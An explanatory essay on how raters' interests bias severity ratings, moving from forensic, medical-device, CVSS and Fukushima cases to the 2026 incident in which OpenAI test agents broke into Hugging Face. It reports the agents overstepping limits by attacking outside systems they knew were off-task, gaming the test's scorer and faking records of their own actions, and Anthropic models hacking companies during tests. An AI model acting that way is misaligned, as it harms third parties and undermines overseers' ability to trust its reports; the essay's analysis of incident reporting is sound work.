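In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a friend who says it is "impossible to disentangle real concerns from fear mongering" when companies use fear as marketing. Marcus takes this as an argument for government oversight, which may well be right, but "impossible" is too strong. Epoch AI disentangled quite a lot using benchmarks and public records, without having to work out what anyone at Anthropic wanted. A motive is a reason to check a rating, but it can't show that the rating is wrong, because people with a motive to call an incident minor will also call it minor when it really is minor.

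Some invented numbers show how much weight such a rating deserves. Suppose that one in five incidents is serious, and that a developer says "minor" about 90 per cent of minor incidents and 60 per cent of serious ones. Out of 100 incidents:

| | Developer says "minor" | Developer says "serious" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Serious incidents | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

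Before the developer rates an incident, the chance that it is serious is 20 per cent. A "minor" rating lowers that chance to 12 in 84, or about 14 per cent, and a "serious" rating raises it to 8 in 16, or 50 per cent. The developer hides most of its serious incidents, yet 72 of its 84 "minor" ratings are correct because most incidents are minor. Even this developer's "minor" rating is weak evidence that the incident was minor, so it is a mistake to conclude from that rating that the company must be covering up something serious.

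The developer's rating of "serious" is stronger evidence than a rating of "minor" because it goes against the developer's interest. The developer calls 40 per cent of serious incidents "serious" but only 10 per cent of minor ones, so that rating multiplies the odds that an incident is serious by four, from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 1. The developer calls 60 per cent of serious incidents and 90 per cent of minor ones "minor", so that rating multiplies the odds by only two thirds.

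This depends on what the developer's interest is. The next table, again with invented numbers, keeps the share of serious incidents at one in five and varies the rater.

| Rater | Says "serious" about minor incidents | Says "serious" about serious incidents | Chance of serious after "minor" | Chance of serious after "serious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in the example | 10% | 40% | 14% | 50% |
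| Developer more afraid of lawsuits | 2% | 40% | 13% | 83% |
| Developer that wants publicity | 30% | 40% | 18% | 25% |
| Safety campaigner | 60% | 90% | 6% | 27% |
| Coder with no stake | 10% | 90% | 3% | 69% |

A developer that wants publicity will call a fair number of minor incidents serious, so its rating of "serious" should barely change a reader's estimate of severity. For this reason, Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were weaker evidence than an ordinary admission of fault, even though they also invited regulation. A coder with no stake is more convincing than the developer in the example, whether the coder rates the incident serious or minor. An admission that an incident was serious is stronger evidence than a neutral opinion only if the speaker almost never says this about a minor incident, as with the developer that fears lawsuits.

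Real statements need the same care. Anthropic's admission that Claude had invented data cost it something, because it made the espionage campaign look less impressive. So did the result of one of its Mythos tests, described in *Against credulous AI hype*. The model fully succeeded at a type of exploit 72 per cent of the time, but only 4.4 per cent of the time after Anthropic removed two bugs that it had nearly always relied on. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a group that encourages people to work on AI risk, had made an alarming video about Mythos. Asked whether people had overstated the model's abilities, he answered "I'm 50/50 on that" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

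Some concessions give up less than they seem to. Fort wrote that Mythos "validates the approach" of using AI to find flaws, which is the approach AISLE sells. AISLE's researchers conceded more when they acknowledged that building working exploits might take a model like Mythos, since exploitation is where Epoch AI later found the clearest jump. Companies can also make a small admission to seem candid about everything else.

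Nobody knows the percentages for real developers or campaigners, though experiments on raters with a stake give some idea of how far an interest can move a judgement. We can use the invented percentages to calculate what happens when the developer in the example and the campaigner rate the same incident without influencing each other. If both say "serious", the chance that it is serious is 60 per cent. If both say "minor", it is 4 per cent. In 54 incidents out of 100, the developer says "minor" and the campaigner says "serious", which leaves the chance at 20 per cent, the same as before either rated the incident.

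## Does a rater's interest change the rating?

Experiments show that a rater's interest can change the rating even when every rater has the same evidence. In the best-known experiment, forensic experts scored identical case files differently depending on which side they thought was paying them. Evidence from severity schemes in use is harder to interpret, because a rating that turns out too low may result from bias, an honest mistake, or facts that nobody had at the time.

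### Experts who thought they had a client

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training on two instruments for assessing sex offenders. In return, the experts agreed to come back some weeks later and score case files for pay. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 returned, and each heard a lawyer speak for about 15 minutes. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. The researchers assigned the sides at random and gave both the same files. Only four people guessed that the job was fake, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

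The PCL-R, which measures psychopathic traits, depends heavily on clinical judgement. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending, is more structured. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

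| Instrument | Effect size (*d*) | Chance that a random prosecution expert scores an offender higher than a random defence expert |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R (more subjective) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R (more structured) | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |

The last column converts *d* into a probability, assuming scores follow a bell curve. A probability of 50 per cent would mean no effect. Few if any of the Static-99R differences were statistically significant, so the pressure may have had almost no effect on scores from this structured instrument.

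On the PCL-R, the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. Evaluators often treat a score of 30 out of 40 as a sign of danger, so three points can matter. The researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a court might. In 29 per cent of pairings, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary measurement error should produce less than 3 per cent of the time.

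These are averages, and Murrie said not every expert showed bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The experiment had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether only one side's ratings shifted or both sides' did.

The experts were poor judges of their own bias. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to bias, public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced colleagues. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a "blind spot". A rater's sincere assurance of neutrality is therefore weak evidence that the rating is unbiased.

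Real court cases show an even larger gap. In 23 Texas trials that Murrie's team studied earlier, *d* was 1.03 on the PCL-R. But lawyers can choose experts who already lean their way, and experts can choose their clients. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016), a survey of 206 forensic psychologists, found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence. Random assignment rules out this kind of selection as an explanation for the gap in the 2013 experiment. The difference between the trial and experimental figures doesn't measure selection alone, though, because experts in real trials also talk to the lawyers for longer and may see different evidence.

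A structured instrument also leaves room for bias. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 experts for *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (2015) and found that the side they usually worked for predicted how they reported and interpreted the scores, so two experts who agree on a score can still give a court different impressions of the danger.

Allegiance doesn't always show up in the final rating. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case. They told each participant that they had been retained by the defence, by lawyers on the prosecution side or by the court. The three groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but participants on the defence side emphasised evidence against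 the child's statement more than those on the prosecution side did. The sample was smaller than the planned 206, and participants earned only a small voucher or course credit, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the ratings. Two earlier studies that tried to create allegiance with letters from the hiring side got opposite results.

### Political commitments

Many people who rate AI incidents are not working for a client but are committed to a cause. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people judge evidence, knowingly or not, in the way that suits their interests or commitments. *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) tested whether motivated reasoning affects what people see.

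Participants in the study acted as jurors in a lawsuit over a demonstration that the police had broken up. Everyone watched the same video. Half believed it showed an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic. The other half believed it showed a protest outside a recruitment centre against the US military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members. The jurors then reported what had happened, including whether the protesters had blocked pedestrians or screamed in their faces.

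Jurors with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about a protest when they were told the same story about what it was for, and so did jurors who shared an outlook but were told different stories. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, the researchers had checked beforehand with judges and lawyers that viewers would believe either story.

These disputes were about observable behaviour, so a clearer definition of "blocking" might not have settled them. People reading the logs of an AI agent that has switched off a monitor could disagree in a similar way. One reader may see deception and another a clumsy attempt to finish the task, depending partly on what each already believes about AI.

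Professional training seems to protect against some of this. In *Ideology or situation sense*, a later experiment by Kahan and others, participants decided whether a police officer had broken the law by warning a counselling centre that an activist might infiltrate it. Among students with an egalitarian and individualist outlook, 86 per cent found a violation when the centre opposed abortion, but 65 per cent when it supported abortion rights. Among students with a hierarchical and communitarian outlook, the figures were 63 and 78 per cent. Practising lawyers overwhelmingly interpreted the law the same way in both versions.

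Murrie's experts were also experienced professionals, yet their scores still shifted. Perhaps training reduces the influence of politics on people's judgment more than it reduces the influence of clients, but the tasks were so different that this is only a guess.

### Deaths in the medical device database

When people rate real incidents, nobody assigns their interests at random, so researchers have to infer bias from the pattern of errors. Honest errors should usually fall on both sides of the right answer, while bias should push ratings towards whatever suits the rater.

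The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a database of problems with medical devices. Whoever files a report also classifies it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. More than 95 per cent of reports come from manufacturers, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA wants a report classified as a death if the device might have contributed to one or the cause of death is unknown.

Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device*, used software to find 290,141 reports whose wording suggested a death or serious injury. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths. The researchers read a random 1,000 of the others and found that the patient had died in 23 per cent of them. This implies that about 31,552 deaths, or 17 per cent of the total, were filed under less serious categories.

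The FDA reviews every report of a death but lacks the capacity to review most others, according to ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds*. The FDA disputes this and says it reviews all reports. If ICIJ is right, a manufacturer that files a death as a malfunction may avoid any review.

This pattern doesn't establish bias, although it would be expected from self-interested manufacturers. Lalani and colleagues looked for deaths only among reports with other labels, so they could find errors in only one direction. The FDA also objected that many of the devices were for very ill patients, who may have died of their underlying illness. That objection is fair only where the reporter knew the cause of death. The study also had a conflict of interest, since one of its authors runs the company that made the software.

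Raters sometimes overrate severity too. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on devices that use AI and found only two labelled as deaths, both involving the same blood glucose monitor. According to the text of both reports, the death was unrelated to the device, so the label was too severe. Two reports are too few to show which way the errors usually go. A better test would compare manufacturers' labels with hospitals' labels for similar events.

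Late reports raise the same difficulty. AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) describes a *BMJ* study of 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 per cent within the required 30 days and 9.1 per cent more than 180 days after the event. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Some manufacturers may have delayed reporting bad news, and others may have heard late from a hospital.

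Events that never reach the database may be a bigger problem than wrong labels. MedTech Dive, citing Lalani and colleagues, reports that 32,000 women complained to the manufacturer of Essure, a permanent birth control device, between 2002 and 2013. The FDA received 1,023 reports, about 3 per cent as many. Not every complaint would have met the threshold for a mandatory report, but the manufacturer decided which ones did.

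### Software flaws under CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software. A scorer answers eight questions about a flaw, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score a few known flaws. Their study shows how far ratings can vary when raters have no obvious stake.

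Participants had to judge whether an attack comes over a network or requires local access. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that attackers exploit with a malicious document, about 60 per cent chose local access and 40 per cent chose network. Participants also had to judge "scope", meaning whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. They split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for all five flaws for which the researchers examined it. About 30 per cent of participants had never read the official documentation.

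Nine months later, 59 participants each scored two of the same flaws again, and 68 per cent gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 67 stayed at the same level, 27 went up and 24 went down. Honest errors would be expected to go in both directions about equally, as these did. In Murrie's experiment, the two sides' scores differed in the direction that favoured the supposed client.

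A determined scorer can choose the formula's inputs to get the result they want. One participant thought a minor weakness deserved a low score and admitted to "arbitrarily selecting" a physical attack, one that requires hands-on access, to get it. This participant had no evident financial interest, but a software vendor could use the same method to play down a flaw in its own product, and its answers would still look like a technical assessment.

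Under the official rules, a score should not depend on who does the scoring, and software vendors are expected to be among the scorers. If a vendor gives its own flaw a 6 and an independent analyst gives it an 8, the vendor may be protecting its reputation, it may know that a default setting blocks most attacks, or the two may just disagree, as scorers often do. In an earlier survey that Wunder and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of participants' ratings differed in severity level from those in the US National Vulnerability Database. A single gap between a vendor and an independent scorer is therefore weak evidence of bias. A consistent gap in the vendor's favour across hundreds of flaws would be much stronger evidence, especially if it persisted once both sides had the same technical details.

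### Fukushima on the nuclear scale

According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, each country rates its own events on the seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). A government may therefore have to announce how badly an industry it regulates has failed.

After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan's nuclear safety authority first rated the accident at level 4. By 18 March it was rating the reactors separately, most of them at level 5, as Albright and Walrond describe in *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*. On 12 April it raised the rating for the whole accident to level 7, the highest level, which only Chernobyl had reached before.

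Part of the explanation is that facts arrived late. New data showed that the plant had released some 370,000 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine and caesium, more than officials had thought, according to KUNC's *Fukushima vs Chernobyl still not equal* (2011). Much of this had escaped in the early days of the crisis, and the plant's condition had not recently worsened.

What counted as one event also changed. Japan had first recorded eight separate events at Fukushima Daiichi and a neighbouring plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7*. The level 7 rating combined three reactors into one event and used their total release, according to Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale*. Albright and Walrond had already pointed out that the radioactivity from the different buildings was a collective hazard. Separate ratings for each reactor made the accident look smaller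 without any error in measurement, as separate entries for each family would have done in the Dutch benefits scandal.

Neither explanation requires bias. The authority called its level 5 rating provisional and later chose level 7 itself, though the higher rating was hardly in the interest of the industry or the government. The increase alone doesn't show that the authority deliberately rated the accident too low. Showing that would require evidence of what officials believed about the release on 18 March. Even honest raters will tend to rate too low at first if they count only confirmed releases. In 2013 Japan also raised its rating of a radioactive water leak at the plant from level 1 to level 3, as Kiger (2013) reported in *Fukushima Leak's 'Level 3' Rating*. Two upward revisions are too few to tell whether the regulator was following a cautious rule or was reluctant to give high ratings.

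Critics of the scale also complain that it gives accidents of very different sizes the same rating, an objection that has little to do with interests. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both at level 7 because the scale has nothing higher. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the raised severity rating at Fukushima*, the epidemiologist Richard Wakeford said that Fukushima's release was around 10 per cent of Chernobyl's and that Chernobyl had a much greater radiological impact. Merrifield (2011) wrote in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* that the announcement of the rating heightened international concern that things might get worse. Someone who called the rating misleading might have wanted to protect the nuclear industry, but could also have been making a fair point about the scale.

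### How much carries over to AI incidents?

None of these studies asked people with a stake to rate AI incidents, and the coders in the agreement studies described earlier had no evident stake. Researchers could fairly easily test the effect directly by giving coders the same incident reports and telling half of them that they worked for the developer and half that they worked for a claimant. They would need about 64 coders on each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.5, and about 800 on each side for an effect of *d* = 0.14.

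Until someone runs that test, the forensic results give a rough idea of how large the effect might be. The next table applies the midpoints of Murrie's ranges, 0.70 for the subjective instrument and 0.28 for the structured one, to a severity threshold. It assumes coders' judgements follow a bell curve and the two sides move equally far from neutral. Each figure is the share of coders who would place the incident above the threshold.

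| Incident and scale | No stake | Developer's side | Claimant's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline incident, subjective scale | 50% | 36% | 64% |
| Borderline incident, structured scale | 50% | 44% | 56% |
| Clearly serious incident, subjective scale | 90% | 82% | 95% |
| Clearly serious incident, structured scale | 90% | 87% | 92% |

Allegiance of this size matters most for borderline incidents. It should also matter more for harms the coder has to interpret, such as damage to civil rights, than for deaths or financial losses. The developer in the earlier invented example called only 40 per cent of serious incidents "serious", far below the 82 per cent in this table. Allegiance like that of the forensic experts would not explain a rate that low. The developer would probably have to be concealing facts or knowingly giving false ratings.

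The forensic experiment is a poor comparison for concealment, because Murrie's experts all received the same complete files and could not remove a page. An AI developer often controls the logs, decides which to release and may be the only party that knows an incident happened. The Essure complaints are a closer parallel to that situation than the PCL-R scores.

The incentives also differ. The forensic experts could be swayed by a short talk and a few hundred dollars, while a developer's employees may be swayed by their salaries, shares and years of loyalty. But employees may also face legal trouble if an investigator later finds that they lied. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is closer to a developer's position, because factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors.

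Experiments on people also can't show whether AI raters favour the companies that made them. The MIT tracker has used Anthropic's models to rate incidents, some of which involve Anthropic. Researchers could test for such bias by changing only the company's name in an incident report and checking whether the model's severity rating changes.

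## How was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 classified?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They injured nobody and took a limited amount of data. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, while California's emergency office said it fell below the threshold for a mandatory report. Both can be right, because OpenAI was judging what the agents' behaviour implied about future models, and California was applying a definition that depends mostly on deaths and injuries.

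### What happened

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other. It had also left off some of the safeguards used in its public products, in order to measure the agents' full ability. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

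*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. About 95 per cent of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

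According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Along the way, they broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. They then gained administrator control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

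| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alarm follows an outage; OpenAI takes the affected system offline, and testing resumes on 7 July |
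| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, links it to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

### How each party described it

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's first public label, on 21 July, was "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". This label rates the incident as severe, but it also advertises the models. As with the invented developer that wants publicity, it therefore gives readers little reason to change their estimate of severity. OpenAI's admission that its staff let the test continue after the alarm on 27 June is stronger evidence,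 because it doesn't advertise the models and could help anyone who sues the company.

By late August OpenAI was also calling the agents' behaviour misaligned, meaning that it conflicted with the goals OpenAI had set. But some of its wording still made the incident look milder. In its summary, OpenAI quotes agents that "walked away" from the attack but doesn't give their number. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the message board while the attack was growing, and that over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI had improved at least some of its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation.

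In California, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident didn't have to be reported.

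The office had a stake in the answer too. OpenAI had connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August, six days before the hearing. If the incident had qualified, the office would have had to ask whether OpenAI had missed the deadline. But saying it didn't qualify made the law look weak, and Governor Gavin Newsom had praised that law. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation of the hack.

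State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener said the critics who had called such risks science fiction "were wrong". He is running for Congress and gains if the incident vindicates the bill, but he has also benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so, though Khanna cited the incident as a reason for federal regulation.

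On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

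The proposal goes further than the current law because the word "could" would bring in some near misses. But it would leave out much of what happened in July. Agents that took over only OpenAI's own research cluster, or falsified records of their own actions, would not seem to qualify, because they would not threaten another company's secrets. The definition therefore covers the part of the incident that Hugging Face had already made public, but not the parts that only OpenAI could see.

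Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions over four and a half days and argues that they "do not make a rogue AI". Dubach wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted and from what Hugging Face confirmed. Dubach is right to be cautious about the count, since software can easily repeat a harmless action thousands of times. The evidence that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack they recognised as outside their task is more worrying than the number of actions.

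In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the incident as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But their bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Under that wording, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the incident. The mismatch may be due to timing, because the draft dates from 13 July, before the public knew about the hack.

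### What did OpenAI file with the EU?

The most direct evidence comes from a European Commission official, who told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July and announced this on 21 July, so if the official was right, OpenAI probably notified the Commission within about a day of making that link. The official expected more information and had not yet decided whether to "follow up more formally".

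This shows that OpenAI gave notice, but not that it filed a formal serious-incident report. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also says that OpenAI "notified" the EU authorities. The formal report that the Commission has confirmed is about a different incident, in which OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and left roughly 18,000 posts there, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains. In another case, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

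Whether an incident has a formal report is a poor guide to its severity. The wiki takeover did no measurable harm but has a confirmed report, while the Hugging Face hack has only a confirmed notice. A company may have reasons to report more than the law requires. OpenAI had just promised to disclose more about misaligned models, and under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

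Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face hack depends partly on which model did the damage. The Next Web notes that Article 55 of the AI Act covers models that a company has placed on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. But it had released GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably including in the EU. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The legal duty to report may therefore depend on what the Sol agents did, though they made up only about 5 per cent of the agents. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, the Act might not have covered the same damage.

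*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

The Commission has acted as if the Act does apply. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

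None of these statements calls the hack a "serious incident". The Commission also has an interest in reading the Act broadly, because a broad reading would extend its new powers to models inside a company's laboratory. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), those powers began on 2 August, so it is unclear whether the Commission could fine OpenAI over a report due in July.

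### The incident under each scheme

Only the first result in this table is official. The others come from applying each scheme's published criteria to the facts in the two August reports, and a regulator or a tracker's own coders could rate the incident differently.

| Scheme | Result | Fact that decides it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, according to California | Not reportable | Apparently the lack of deaths, injuries or clear catastrophic risk | Official |
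| SB 53, deception clause | Probably not reportable, but close | Potential harm | Author's application |
| EU AI Act, definition alone | Doubtful | Realised harm: whether the damage to Hugging Face was "serious" | Author's application |
| EU Code of Practice | Reportable within five days | Intrusion into another company's systems | Author's application |
| OECD, harm that happened | AI incident, but not a serious one | Intrusion into another company's systems | Author's application |
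| OECD, harm that could follow | Serious AI hazard | Potential harm | Author's application |
| MIT tracker | No higher than 2 or 3 in any category | Realised harm | Author's application |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied SB 53 to the incident shortly after it happened. Three of the law's four clauses require actual harm of a kind that did not occur, so the classification depends on the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring.

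Arnold and Llerena wrote before the public knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation then found faked records of the agents' own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These fakes were small tests meant to fool the scorer, not OpenAI's staff. OpenAI could argue that a test scorer is not part of its "controls or monitoring". California could reply that a falsified transcript misleads anyone who relies on it, including the people investigating an attack. Snow gave the state's answer 16 days before the investigators published this evidence.

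The clause excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion. Mission Local omits this distinction when it describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation".

The incident would probably fail on the last requirement, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider it far from an event that kills many people or destroys vast amounts of property. Yet the statute's definition of catastrophic risk does describe cyberattacks without human oversight, though on a far larger scale than this one. A lawyer arguing that the incident counts could also quote OpenAI's own phrase, "warning shot". California's conclusion is defensible,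 but the case was closer than the office's statements suggest.

Under the EU AI Act's definition, the best argument for reporting the incident is serious harm to Hugging Face's property. The agents took code and credentials, but the financial loss is hard to judge from outside. If the internal data included personal information, a regulator might also find a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, avoids much of this difficulty because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. A break-in to another company's live systems fits that description well, even if the financial loss is small.

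Under the OECD's definitions, the intrusion counts as an "AI incident" because it harmed another company's property. The known damage seems too limited for a "serious" incident. But the July events also count as a serious hazard, because agents that can break into live systems, and will do so to pass a test, could plausibly cause a serious incident. If Hugging Face's defences had held, the hazard classification would be much the same, but there would be no incident at Hugging Face to rate.

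MIT's classification doesn't count what the agents might have done next, so a coder would probably choose 2 or 3 for property damage, something similar for privacy or infrastructure, and 1 for bodily harm. These scores would put the incident below Gomez and colleagues' threshold for an international response, although OpenAI calls it a warning shot for the world.

### What the outside investigators agreed to leave out

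OpenAI limited the investigation by METR and Redwood to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message board, in May, and the last six days of the incident, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, none of them about how severe the incident was. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, how they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test contributed.

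The investigation's limits make it hard to use as the basis for a severity rating. Wijk and colleagues provide excellent evidence on causation because they read the agents' reasoning. But they agreed not to examine the extent of the security breach, so a coder has to take the harm figures largely from OpenAI. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the information most needed to estimate possible harm.

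OpenAI's technical report describes the missed warnings in May and June, so the dates did not keep those events secret. But Wijk and colleagues did not check that account, so anyone who wants to rate negligence as well as harm has to rely on the company's version. OpenAI says CrowdStrike, a security company, validated its key findings, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the outside report "did a good job" but hardly dealt with OpenAI's organisational failures.

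OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. Forensic experts who hope to work for the same lawyer again face a similar pressure, though few admit it. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions.

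The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, so the investigators warn that the summaries may be too charitable. The investigators saw no specific case of Sol deliberately misleading them, but they could not rule it out.

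OpenAI did cooperate, even though it had an interest in a mild report. It invited the investigators back twice after they complained of gaps in the data, and eventually gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. They estimate that their final set covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. For the agreed period and questions, the transcripts are much better evidence than a company's word.

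### How Anthropic described its own incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own records, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case. An increase in known incidents after a search like this is weak evidence that models had become more dangerous, because nobody had looked as hard before.

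Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, contains descriptions that support both milder and harsher ratings. It says that the models had been told they were in a simulation and that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, which favours the company's models, though not its engineers. It also reports no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which lowers their apparent severity and helps to keep them outside SB 53's deception clause. Anthropic could have sought the mildest rating by blaming only the misconfiguration, but it also judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

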